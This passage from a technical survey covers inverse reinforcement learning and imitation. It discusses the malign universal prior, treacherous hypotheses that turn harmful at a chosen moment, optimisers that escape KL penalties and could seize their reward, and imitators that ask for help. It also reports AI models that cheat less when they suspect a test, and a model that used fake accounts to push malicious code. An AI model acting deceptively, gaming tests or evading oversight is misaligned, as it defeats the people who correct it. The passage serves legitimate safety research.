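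Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use a formula that shows exactly what such comparisons leave open. RLHF usually penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour, with a strength β. If training finds the best policy, the reward for response y to prompt x is

R(x, y) = β log(π_after(y|x) / π_before(y|x)) + c(x)

where c(x) can be any number for each prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share it, so it never affects which one the model should prefer. Beigi and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on five known reward models in turn. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. A new model trained on the inferred reward won 46 to 49% of comparisons against the original trained model, where 50% would mean that they were equally good. Beigi and colleagues say that they do not need the exact training reward, only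 one that explains how training changed the model's behaviour.

IRL is less successful when nobody has trained the model on a known reward for the task. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a 20-billion-parameter language model that had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid. They fitted a maximum-entropy model to 3,194 decisions, using the language model's internal activity to describe each state. The inferred values predicted 29% of new actions when the language model had to answer at once and 45% after it had reasoned; random guessing among the four directions would get 25%. The method compares only the states one step ahead, so a high value for the key's square could mean that getting the key is a goal in itself or only a step toward the final goal.

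## Whether long observation rules out adversarial hypotheses

The learner in the office compared only three rewards. A learner with a much broader prior would also consider stranger hypotheses, such as that the woman wants to sit in B until 1 March and then wants someone to lock her into A. Before 1 March, this hypothesis gives each of her choices the same probability as the true one does, so no record of those choices counts against it. A helper that believed this hypothesis would lock her into A on 1 March.

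An *adversarial hypothesis* is a hypothesis about the teacher that predicts as well as the truth until a moment when being wrong does harm. The deposit reward also matched the woman's behaviour until someone locked the door, but it failed then by accident. An adversarial hypothesis fails at a harmful moment either because something inside the hypothesis picks that moment or because a broad prior contains so many hypotheses that some of them fail exactly then.

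### Hypotheses with purposes of their own

In 2016 Christiano argued that something inside a hypothesis could choose when to mislead the learner. He considered the *universal prior* (or Solomonoff prior), which treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of its length. Suppose a learner uses it to predict what a camera will record. The obvious program must describe the laws of physics and then specify the camera's location in the universe, which takes many bits. Another program could describe a different, very simple universe, run it until intelligent beings evolve, and output whatever they write in some easily specified place. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* cites Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few short rules, as evidence that a rich universe can have a very short description.

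These beings might work out that someone elsewhere makes important decisions with the universal prior. They could then write out what that person's camera will record, so that the program containing them predicts well and keeps its weight. When a decision they care about comes up, they would write a false prediction instead. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, describe the worst case, in which the false prediction leads people to build an AI that takes control of the world on the beings' behalf. Christiano suspected that such programs make up the largest part of the universal prior whenever someone uses it for a decision that matters. He considers it possible but not likely that the AI systems people eventually build will have this problem.

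No computer can calculate the universal prior, but a less exotic version of the worry applies to neural networks. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes a network that has learned to pursue its own goal and predicts well only as a means to that goal, because bad predictions would lead training to change the network. The network may stop predicting well once it expects no more changes.

### How much error a long record allows

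The case for trusting long observation rests on a standard result about Bayesian prediction. Let μ be the true hypothesis about how the teacher acts, and w its prior weight. Let ξ be the learner's own prediction, which averages the predictions of all its hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. The probability that ξ gives to a whole record x is then the sum of the probabilities that the hypotheses ν give it, weighted by their priors. Three lines are enough:

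ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x) ≥ w μ(x)

ln(μ(x) / ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w)

E[ln(μ(x₁) / ξ(x₁)) + ln(μ(x₂|x₁) / ξ(x₂|x₁)) + …] ≤ ln(1/w)

The first line holds because μ is one of the terms in the sum and the others cannot be negative. The second takes logarithms. The third splits the record into steps and averages over everything the teacher might do. Each resulting term is the learner's expected prediction error at one step, in nats, which is zero when the learner gives every action its true probability. The total expected error over unlimited time is therefore at most ln(1/w).

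Under this guarantee, if the truth has a prior weight of one in a million, the total error can never exceed 13.8 nats. Suppose the woman always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner guesses each action by drawing at random from its own predictions. The learner will make fewer than 14 wrong guesses on average, however long it watches. An adversarial hypothesis can cause some of these errors, but no more than the limit allows.

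The derivation needs w to be above zero. This is the assumption of *realisability*, that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast episode, gives an example of what happens when the assumption fails. A learner is sure that every second bit in a sequence comes from a fair coin, but only a third of those bits are ones. The learner loses 0.057 nats at each of them, so its total error grows without limit. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy discusses in the episode, lets a learner work with a set of probability distributions, which may contain the true one when a single distribution does not match it.

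*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) doubts that a practical learner could satisfy realisability even if it only had to predict one person. A brain with just 100 neurons, each with ten settings, would have 10¹⁰⁰ configurations. With a prior weight of one in 10¹⁰⁰ on the true configuration, the theorem would still limit total error to only 230 nats. But no computer can keep track of that many hypotheses, so a real learner has to approximate.

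If the learner's best harmless hypothesis is only an approximation, long observation can even favour an adversarial one. Suppose an adversarial hypothesis models the teacher slightly better, with a log loss 0.01 nats lower per step, but turns harmful later. After 1,000 steps, the odds have shifted towards it by a factor of about 22,000.

### Errors that come late

Even with realisability, the theorem limits the total error but not when errors occur. A learner that gives the teacher's actual action a probability of one in 1,000 loses 6.9 nats at that step. With a limit of 13.8 nats, it can make this error twice, and the theorem allows both errors to come after a million perfect steps.

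How much a long record helps depends on how the prior distributes weight across hypotheses. Suppose the woman never varies her choices, and the learner considers the truth and one rival for every step T = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each rival predicts her choices correctly until step T and then predicts something else. Relative to the truth, the rival for step T has a weight of ρ/(T(T+1)), which equals ρ/T − ρ/(T+1). When we add these weights, everything except the first term cancels, so the total is ρ.

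| Steps watched | Weight of all remaining rivals | Weight of the rival due next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ρ | ρ/2 |
| 9 | ρ/10 | ρ/110 |
| 999 | ρ/1,000 | about ρ/1,000,000 |
| 999,999 | ρ/1,000,000 | about ρ/1,000,000,000,000 |

The learner can become quite confident here, although watching removes only the rivals whose dates have passed. It gives no evidence against the remaining ones, so the rival for step 1,000 has exactly as much weight after 999 steps as it did at the start. The next step is fairly safe because the prior gave each date so little weight.

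The same record gives no protection if the whole weight ρ is on a single rival, which predicts that the woman will change her behaviour at step 1,000,000. If ρ is 1, the learner still thinks after 999,999 steps that she is as likely as not to change at the next one. Under both priors, the truth has prior probability 1/(1+ρ), and the total error is exactly ln(1+ρ), the most the theorem allows. The learner makes this error gradually under the spread-out prior, but all at step 1,000,000 under the single-rival prior.

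A prior that favours short descriptions lies somewhere between the two. It gives more weight to "step 1,000,000" than to "step 837,412" because the first is easier to describe. It also gives more weight to any memorable occasion, such as the first time the learner controls something valuable.

A few late errors hardly affect a learner's average accuracy, but they can matter a great deal when a helper acts on its predictions, because some decisions are far more important than others. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* therefore distinguishes between trusting a prior for prediction and trusting it for planning. Rare errors do little harm if they fall at random, but they can be catastrophic if something places them at the worst moment. The post suggests that guarantees might have to weight errors by their importance. The theorem above does not weight errors this way, and a learner that does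 not know the teacher's goals can't easily tell which decisions are important.

### Safe in the end or safe throughout

A learner is *asymptotically safe* if its chance of doing serious harm at each step falls towards zero over time. *Lifetime safety* requires that it probably never does serious harm. Suppose a learner makes a disastrous mistake at step T with probability 1/T, independently of its other mistakes. It is asymptotically safe, but it has a 99.9% chance of making at least one such mistake between steps 1,000 and 1,000,000. If the probability is 1/(T(T+1)) instead, the chance of any such mistake from step 1,000 onwards is only about one in 1,000.

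The prediction-error theorem rules out the more dangerous of these patterns for a learner that keeps watching a teacher whose choices never vary, because the sum of 1/T grows without limit while the learner's total error cannot exceed ln(1/w). So the theorem guarantees more than eventual convergence, but only for predictions of a teacher who keeps acting.

*Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* (2019) argues that designers may have to settle for asymptotic safety, because they can't guarantee with probability 1 that a machine will be safe for its whole lifetime. Even a machine that knew exactly what counts as evidence about human values could learn almost any values from suitable observations, so some sequence of observations would convince it that everyone was better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in a computer's memory, and they could by chance write exactly this sequence.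 In the long run, flipped bits make up a small and steady share of the data, which a competent learner should be able to allow for. The post accepts the risk from cosmic rays and asks whether designers can aim for any stronger formal guarantee than asymptotic safety.

A commenter objected to the title because the argument shows only that certainty is impossible. A designer could still hope to prove that, with high probability, the machine will be almost as good as possible by a given time, and that this probability rises as the machine learns. The commenter expected such results in the kind of environment that IRL usually assumes, but doubted that they exist for environments in general.

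Another commenter pointed to delegative reinforcement learning, in which a machine hands the decision to a human adviser whenever it is unsure that an action is safe. The method has a guarantee that covers the whole run, provided the adviser never falls into a trap (a situation with no way back). To extend this to more realistic environments, the commenter proposed assuming that the adviser always stays within reach of the best course of events. Someone replied that this is usually impossible in the real world. The commenter answered that most reasonable-looking actions have no important irreversible consequences.

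Cosmic rays flip bits at random, so they are very unlikely to produce a harmful message, and engineers can reduce that chance further with better hardware. Nothing comparable reduces the chance that a surviving adversarial hypothesis fails at an important moment.

### Situations that only the learner brings about

Long enough observation will test a rival hypothesis whose predictions change on a set date, but it can't test one whose trigger lies off-path, in a situation that the woman's own behaviour never reaches, like the third room that nobody could enter. An example is the hypothesis that she wants to sit in B as long as she opens the door herself, but wants to stay wherever she is once a machine operates it. As with the plain and deposit rewards, her choices never change the odds, so a rival that starts with a millionth of the truth's weight still has a millionth after ten billion choices.

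This is consistent with the theorem, which counts errors only in records that the teacher produces. When the helper takes over the door, the situation is new, and the woman no longer makes the choices that could correct a mistake. A learner that only watched her beforehand therefore begins the most important phase without having ruled out any of these rival hypotheses.

Whether adversarial hypotheses do damage depends on how the learner uses its predictions. Ramachandran and Amir show that acting on the average reward is best in expectation. A helper that does this will mostly ignore this rival if all rewards lie between −1 and 1, because the rival can then shift the average by no more than two millionths. If the prior sets no limit on rewards, a rival with rewards ten million times larger determines what the helper does.

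An imitator that samples its actions from its predictions of the teacher is also fairly safe, since it follows the rival only about one time in a million. But the theorem guarantees only that the learner gives enough probability to whatever the teacher would do, not that it gives almost none to what the teacher would never do. A machine that searches for the best action can therefore choose one the teacher would never take.

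### An optimiser held close to an imitator

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied such a machine in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. RLHF produces machines of this kind because it penalises a language model for moving away from its original behaviour, which is to predict what people write. Developers hope that the original model will give a very low probability to anything people would never do, and that the penalty will then keep the optimised model from doing it. The usual penalty is the *KL divergence*, the average of ln(π/ξ) over what the optimised policy π does. This is the same measure as the prediction error above, with the optimised policy in place of the truth.

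Cohen and colleagues first show that a machine can be close to an imitator without being close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never press a certain button, and the imitator gives pressing it a probability of 1%. The imitator is still a good predictor, with an error of only 0.01 nats. A machine that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because the machine sometimes presses the button.

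Their main theorem concerns a machine that maximises some score U while staying close to a Bayesian imitator that uses the universal prior. Let E be an event that has never happened before. Once E happens, there is a policy that achieves nearly the highest possible score and whose total divergence from the imitator, over its entire future, is at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits.

K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program. The number vξ is the score the policy has to beat, multiplied by the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a small constant.

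The proof constructs an adversarial hypothesis from any hypothesis ν about how people act by adding a few lines of code. The new hypothesis makes the same predictions as ν until E happens, and then predicts actions that maximise U. It is at most Δ bits longer than ν, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of ν. Until E happens, the two make identical predictions, so observations cannot change this ratio. The same addition works for every ν, so when E happens, the imitator assigns a probability of at least 2^−Δ to people starting to maximise U. The machine can then adopt this behaviour and incur the penalty only once. If Δ is 30 bits, the imitator assigns the change a probability of about one in a billion, and the machine can make it certain with a penalty of 30 bits, or 21 nats.

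The bound does not depend directly on how long the imitator has watched. A longer record matters only because the events that have never happened become harder to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that rises without limit, even the logarithm of the logarithm of time. They compare this to a person's life, in which simple new things still happen after decades, and to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

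Whether the resulting policy is dangerous depends on the score. Cohen and colleagues consider machines that could get the highest reward by seizing control of the reward, which the people the machines imitate would never do. Using total variation distance, another common measure of closeness, makes matters worse. The only actions that then become more probable are the ones best for the score, even if the imitator copies people perfectly.

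They also tried to observe part of this effect in a real language model. Their agent played a tutor in a chat and earned more reward when a separate classifier scored the student's replies as more positive. Mixtral, a language model without this training, wrote the student's replies and also served as the imitator. The agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over each conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

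With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and once the silence had started, Mixtral assigned a high probability to its continuing. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns and very little afterwards. With 10 nats, it moved towards silence with moderate success. GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, compared the conversations and rated Mixtral's own version above the agent's in 85% of cases for the 10-nat budget and 89% for the 20-nat budget.

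With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can adopt behaviour that the imitator expects about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a tutor who repeatedly answers with silence, so Mixtral probably overestimates the likelihood of this simple but strange behaviour. Making the conversations longer while keeping the budget fixed did not reduce the share of empty answers, which stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20.

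The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can switch an imitator to simple, non-human behaviour for a small penalty. It did not test the theorem's claim that the most rewarding behaviours are generally simple. It also did not test whether a machine would wait for a new event, because the agent switched at the start of each conversation. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the full failure and that no real system uses the universal prior. They propose, as a remedy, an imitator that asks for help when uncertain.

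### How much weight such hypotheses deserve

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter, two of the same researchers, defend imitation when no optimiser is involved. They point out that no human has ever gained control over all of humanity. A machine that did so would be an extremely bad imitation of a human, so an advanced imitator very probably would not. This is compatible with the theorem about optimisers, because an imitator follows a hypothesis with a one-in-a-billion probability about once in a billion times, while an optimiser can follow it every time.

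Their answer to Christiano is that the beings in his argument make the hypothesis longer without improving its predictions. The beings don't know which world they should imitate, so they choose at random among worlds where predictions are important and where a false one would pay off. Cohen and Hutter compare three programs that could explain a record of human behaviour:

| Explanation | What the program has to describe |
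|---|---|
| Ordinary physics | How Earth works, and where on Earth the data come from |
| Random choice of a world | What makes a world important and exploitable, which of these worlds Earth is, and where on Earth the data come from |
| Beings who choose a world | Beings who for a while broadcast data from a random important and exploitable world, which of these worlds Earth is, and where on Earth the data come from |

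Cohen and Hutter argue that choosing such a world directly takes less code than describing beings who decide to choose one. The beings would have to be intelligent and willing to spend resources on the project without ever learning whether it worked. Christiano had suggested that the ordinary explanation is long because it has to specify where the camera is, so a shorter one could exist. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings also have to specify where the camera is.

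They add that if the explanation with the beings really were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives too. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes initial scepticism for a similar reason. If a good prior takes seriously the possibility that someone is simulating the learner, then perhaps the learner should too, and nobody is attacking it. The paper also reports a later shift partway towards Christiano's view. A learner that has adversarial hypotheses holds them simply as beliefs about the world. It cannot set them aside for being hostile, because the judgement that they are hostile would be one more belief.

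Others doubt that the beings could carry out their plan. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that no program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program could not, strictly speaking, use it or simulate anyone who does. This objection is weaker against a real learner, which would have to use a computable approximation. The beings would also have to know which part of their world the learner reads as a prediction, and they could not learn this from anything they can observe. Christiano replies that they could write the same message in many likely places at once.

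Cohen and Hutter make a good case that the beings have less weight than a harmless explanation of the same data, but they do not say how much less. Their result is enough for an imitator that acts on its most probable hypotheses, but for an optimiser the size of the difference matters. A harmful hypothesis that is 20 bits longer than a harmless one has about a millionth of the weight, and an optimiser can still adopt it with a penalty of 20 bits, or 14 nats.

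*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* gives several reasons to doubt that adversarial hypotheses are always much longer than harmless ones. Some people hope they are, because an adversarial hypothesis has to contain goals, plans and a way to recognise when to turn harmful, as well as everything needed to predict well. But a learner that watches people already needs a description of goals and planning to predict them, so an adversarial hypothesis can reuse it. A short piece of extra code may also be enough to turn any hypothesis into a treacherous version, as the proof by Cohen and colleagues does. Penalising slow programs may not help either, because a hypothesis that needs a long calculation before it turns harmful can spread it over the whole time that the learner watches.

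Neural networks may be safer in one respect than an ideal Bayesian learner. Bayesian updating does not penalize a dormant adversarial hypothesis as long as its predictions are right, but training a network keeps changing its weights. Cohen and Hutter consider a network in which one part imitates people and another part, with its own goals, lets the imitation through during training and waits for a chance to act. A constant could do everything this second part does during training, so they expect training to erode it or repurpose it. They also see no reason why it should ever learn that its output affects a lasting world outside the network. They call this evidence, not a conclusive argument.

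### When the teacher suspects a test

If the teacher is itself an AI system, the trigger may be its belief about who is watching. The hypotheses "this model does not cheat" and "this model does not cheat when it suspects a test" fit the same test records. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's model Claude Fable a task on which they sometimes cheated, with and without an opening line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single task.

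Even experts with access to the models can disagree about which hypothesis is right. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts during a test to push malicious code on a real software developer, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both found that newer models behaved better. They disagreed about whether the reason was better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Watching AI systems outside tests could help separate the two explanations. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

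## What the learner gains by asking

While the learner only watches, no machine operates the door between the two rooms, so the woman never shows what she would want if one did. A learner that is allowed to ask can find out when the situation arises. But a helper that asks about every step saves her no work, so it must ask few questions and still avoid serious harm between them.

### A teacher who knows about the learner

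Even a learner that never asks gains a lot if the teacher knows it is watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that watches a person make coffee. If the robot adopted the reward it inferred, it would want coffee for itself. Its designers can prevent that by giving it the fixed goal of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. A harder problem is that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the robot. An efficient demonstration doesn't show where the spare coffee is, or what to do when somebody has left the pot on the hotplate. A good teacher would deliberately show both, even though her ordinary behaviour never reaches those situations.

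*Cooperative IRL* models this as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the parameter θ that determines it. The robot has a prior over θ and updates it by watching the person. A better-informed robot earns more reward for both players, so teaching and learning don't need separate rewards.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example to prove that expert behaviour is not always the best way to teach a learner that expects expert behaviour. Suppose a person wants paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each, and a robot starts out treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, an expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, because they are worth 1.02 and a mixed pair is worth 1. The robot would infer a clear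 preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint strategy, she does this whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

In another simulation, teachers steered a robot around a grid, with 500 random rewards in each condition. An expert teacher went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teacher who also visited other rewarding areas gave the robot a better estimate of the reward, and the robot then earned more.

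### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for a lesson

A learner that assumes it is being taught can misread someone who is just going about her day. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to infer whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is simply walking takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass. The robot starts at even odds and sees someone take the pavement. Its probability that the grass is allowed falls to one third if it assumes she is simply walking, and to zero if it assumes she is teaching.

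The opposite mistake, reading a lesson as ordinary behaviour, never does more damage. Let H₀ be a person who simply acts, and R₀ the robot that responds best to her. Let H₁ be a person who teaches R₀ and does at least as well with it as H₀ would, and R₁ the robot that responds best to H₁. If U is the payoff they share, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot responds best to the kind of person it expects, and the middle one holds because H₁ improves on H₀. A robot that expects no teaching but gets some (U(H₁, R₀)) therefore does at least as well as one that expects teaching but gets none (U(H₀, R₁)).

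Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on data from 60 people who had moved through grids of coloured tiles. Each of three colours could be safe or lose them two points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others knew that a learner would study their moves and that they would also earn the points it scored. The robot that assumed no teaching inferred the reward more accurately than the other robot from the first group, and at least as accurately from the second. One reason is that people vary. The model of a teaching person fitted only 70% of those trying to teach better than the model of a person who simply acts. A mixture of the two models predicted their behaviour much better, but using it did not improve the robot's inferences. Christiano's warning that predictive accuracy is the wrong test for a model of human error therefore also applies to models of teaching.

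### Correcting the learner when it surprises the teacher

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the learner proposes a policy for each of a series of tasks. Each task has its own known reward, such as points for parking a car. The person also has preferences that hold across all the tasks and that the learner doesn't know, such as not boxing in the neighbours. If the proposed policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates the best behaviour.

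A learner normally can't infer the scale of an optimal teacher's reward from her choices, but known task rewards provide a scale for comparison. If the woman earns 1 point per step for staying in A and still goes to B, being in B must be worth more than 1 point per step to her. Observing her choices across all possible tasks would determine her reward up to an added constant.

The learner represents each candidate reward as a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each unknown weight. It encloses the candidates in an ellipsoid and acts as if the centre were the true reward. After a surprise, it knows that the person prefers the demonstrated behaviour to the proposed one, which the reward at the centre does not. The learner can therefore cut the ellipsoid in half through its centre, discard one half and draw a new ellipsoid around the other. With ten dimensions, this reduces the volume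 by at least 4.4%. The cuts never remove rewards very close to the truth, so the volume can't shrink forever. If every weight lies between −1 and 1, the number of surprises is at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

For ten weights and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,065. If the tasks arrive in the worst possible order, any learner will face at least on the order of d log(1/ε) surprises. A learner that chooses the tasks needs only about log(1/ε) demonstrations, however many states there are.

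The learner may stop making mistakes long before it knows the reward. If the same task comes up every day, it can keep copying the first demonstration. Its estimate is guaranteed to be within ε of the true reward only when its behavior would not surprise the person on any possible task.

This guarantee limits how often the learner errs but not how much harm an error does. If the person can check a plan before anyone carries it out, a mistake only means that the person has to give a demonstration. Amin and colleagues also analyse a more practical version in which the learner acts first and the person points out a bad step afterwards, so one of the permitted mistakes could be irreversible.

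### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents a learner for an environment that never restarts. Earlier theory assumed that the environment does restart, as if a driver got a new car after every crash. The learner acts in the teacher's place by imitating her, without inferring her goal, and can hand any choice back to her.

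The imitator keeps a posterior over hypotheses about how the teacher acts and updates it only on the teacher's own choices. At each step it ranks the hypotheses by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the total probability of itself and those ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the teacher with the remaining probability.

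Suppose a helper operates the door of room A for the woman, and three hypotheses are the leading candidates. One is true, one is slightly wrong, and one is adversarial and becomes harmful on 1 March.

| | Open the door | Leave it shut | Lock it | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True hypothesis | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | |
| Slightly wrong hypothesis | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | |
| Adversarial hypothesis before 1 March | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | |
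| Adversarial hypothesis on 1 March | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Imitator before 1 March | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Imitator on 1 March | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The adversarial hypothesis can't cause the imitator to lock the door, because the true hypothesis gives locking a probability of zero. It can only cause the imitator to ask the woman a question, and her answer then refutes the adversarial hypothesis. Unlike a passive learner, the imitator can ask in the situation its own actions have created.

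This protection lasts as long as the true hypothesis stays among the leaders. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, it stays there forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. With w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, this probability is at least 99%. A smaller α makes the imitator safer but requires it to consider more hypotheses and ask more often.

The questions become rarer over time. Let q be the probability of asking at a given step and k the number of actions. Then

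E[sum of q³ over all steps] ≤ k α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

The imitator can't keep asking 1% of the time forever, because each step would add a millionth to this sum, which is finite. It could still ask infinitely often. If q were 1/√t at step t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and never stop.

With three actions and the values above, the limit is about 7 × 10¹⁹, so the theorem would allow the imitator to ask at every step for longer than anyone could wait. It asked far less in a simulation by Cohen and colleagues, where it started with about half a million hypotheses and imitated a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. Over 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. The theorem's limit for this case is above 10⁵⁰.

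Their main theorem concerns events that would be unlikely if the teacher acted all the time. Let p be the probability of such an event within t steps, and s the limit on the sum of cubes. While the truth stays among the leaders, the probability that the event happens under the imitator is at most roughly

t²s / (ln(t²s / 27p))³

The bound approaches zero as p does, but very slowly. With the values above and 1,000 steps, the bound is below 1 only if p is smaller than about e to the power of −400 million. So in practice the theorem protects only against things the teacher would essentially never do, though Cohen and colleagues think much tighter bounds may be possible.

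The theorem also assumes that the teacher and the environment respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. If the woman behaves differently once a machine operates her door, the imitator still converges to her new behaviour, but the bound on unlikely events no longer applies. All these results also assume realisability.

### How many questions adversarial hypotheses can force

Christiano raised a difficulty in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 post that introduced the imitator. Suppose there are 1,000 equally probable hypotheses about the teacher, of which one is true, and 1,000 decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one of these decisions, all 999 false hypotheses lead to the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, 998 of the false hypotheses lead to the same action as the true one, and one leads to a different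 action. The learner sees 999 hypotheses against one every time and can't tell whether the odd one out is true, so it has to ask every time.

Cohen pointed out that earlier answers would gradually rule out dissenters, so the decisions are not quite alike, but agreed with the conclusion. With N hypotheses, the learner may need N questions, so the number of questions grows as one over the prior weight of the truth. The limit on total prediction error grows only with the logarithm of N. In Christiano's example, a learner that always followed the majority would make a single mistake, well within the limit of ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, but that mistake would be the catastrophe.

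The right model of a person presumably has an astronomically small prior weight, so needing this many questions would make the method useless. Cohen replied that the example is unrealistic because most wrong hypotheses would fail early and in large numbers. After that, the number of questions should depend on how probable the treacherous hypotheses are compared with the true one. Christiano agreed that this might happen but wanted a theorem, since safety would depend on that step.

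Vanessa Kosoy, who works on infra-Bayesianism, then sketched one for a simple case with two actions, 0 and 1, and hypotheses that make definite predictions. Kosoy assumes that the true hypothesis has prior weight of at least δ, so the learner can discard every hypothesis with a lower weight. Adversarial hypotheses together have prior weight of at most ε. A learner that used only harmless hypotheses would be safe, and asking never does harm.

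At each step, let p₀ and p₁ be the combined prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and 1, respectively. The learner chooses 0 if p₀ exceeds p₁ by more than ε or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 1. It chooses 1 in the reverse case and otherwise asks. When one side leads by more than ε, removing every adversarial hypothesis could not change which side is ahead, so the learner makes the same choice it would make using the harmless hypotheses alone.

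At first, the learner asks only when the two sides have nearly equal weight, so each answer eliminates about half of the total. After about log(1/ε) questions, the remaining weight is close to ε. From then on each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis, which weighs at least δ, so about ε/δ more questions are enough. The total is on the order of

log(1/ε) + ε/δ

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the learner needs about 7 questions for the first phase and 10 for the second, or 17 in all. In Christiano's example, nearly all the weight is on bad hypotheses, so ε is close to 1, δ is still 0.001, and the formula again gives about 1,000 questions. The learner needs few questions only if adversarial hypotheses have little weight compared with the truth.

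Christiano accepted that this settles the number of questions for teachers who never vary their choices. For teachers who act partly at random, he expected the learner to need about ε²/δ² questions, because an adversarial hypothesis could then do damage by slightly shifting many probabilities. In the example, the learner would need about 100 questions instead of 10.

### Whether the ratio is small

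Nobody knows how large ε/δ is for a realistic prior. Christiano gave significant probability to 2¹⁰⁰ or more. At 2¹⁰⁰, a learner asking a billion questions per second would need about 40 trillion years. Christiano pointed out that if a model of a person takes a trillion bits, the ratio gets this large when the harmless version is just 100 bits longer than an adversarial one, a difference of 0.00000001%.

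Cohen expected the harmless version of a hypothesis to be shorter, because removing the treacherous part should leave a simpler program. Christiano answered that part of a program can take more code to write on its own than the whole program does. The shortest model of a person may be a program that writes a second, much longer program and then runs it. If the short program produces the long one by reasoning with goals of its own, the learner can't simply delete that reasoning and keep the long program.

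Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about whether treacherous hypotheses would turn harmful one at a time. If a million of them turn harmful at the same moment, a single question can remove them all. Cohen thought many would turn harmful together, because some moments are much more valuable than others and no hypothesis gains by using up the teacher's patience to help the others. Christiano replied that a competent hypothesis would avoid turning harmful when the learner was likely to ask. If there are more treacherous hypotheses than questions the teacher will answer, some can succeed when she isn't asked.

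Even a moderate ratio could require much more computation. Christiano expects efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time, as a trained neural network does, but this method has to run every serious candidate, which could multiply the computation needed for an action by ε/δ. He also questioned whether waiting is always safe, since many machines that rely on the same method might all stop to ask at once.

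Another commenter objected that the post avoided the problem by assuming a perfect Bayesian learner. After others explained that Bayesian updating represented the training process, the commenter withdrew the objection but still expected most of the danger to come from the ways real training differs from Bayesian updating.

### An adviser who can be corrupted

As early as 2017, Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposed a learner that asks. At any step, the agent can let an adviser choose the action. The adviser knows the environment and the reward, and the agent knows neither. Unlike the imitator, this agent pursues the reward, so it can do better than its adviser.

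If one of a countable set of hypotheses is true, a Bayesian agent whose prior gives each of them some weight approaches the best possible value as it plans further ahead. Agents that learn by trial and error have no such guarantee when some actions are irreversible, because they may have to fall into a trap to discover it.

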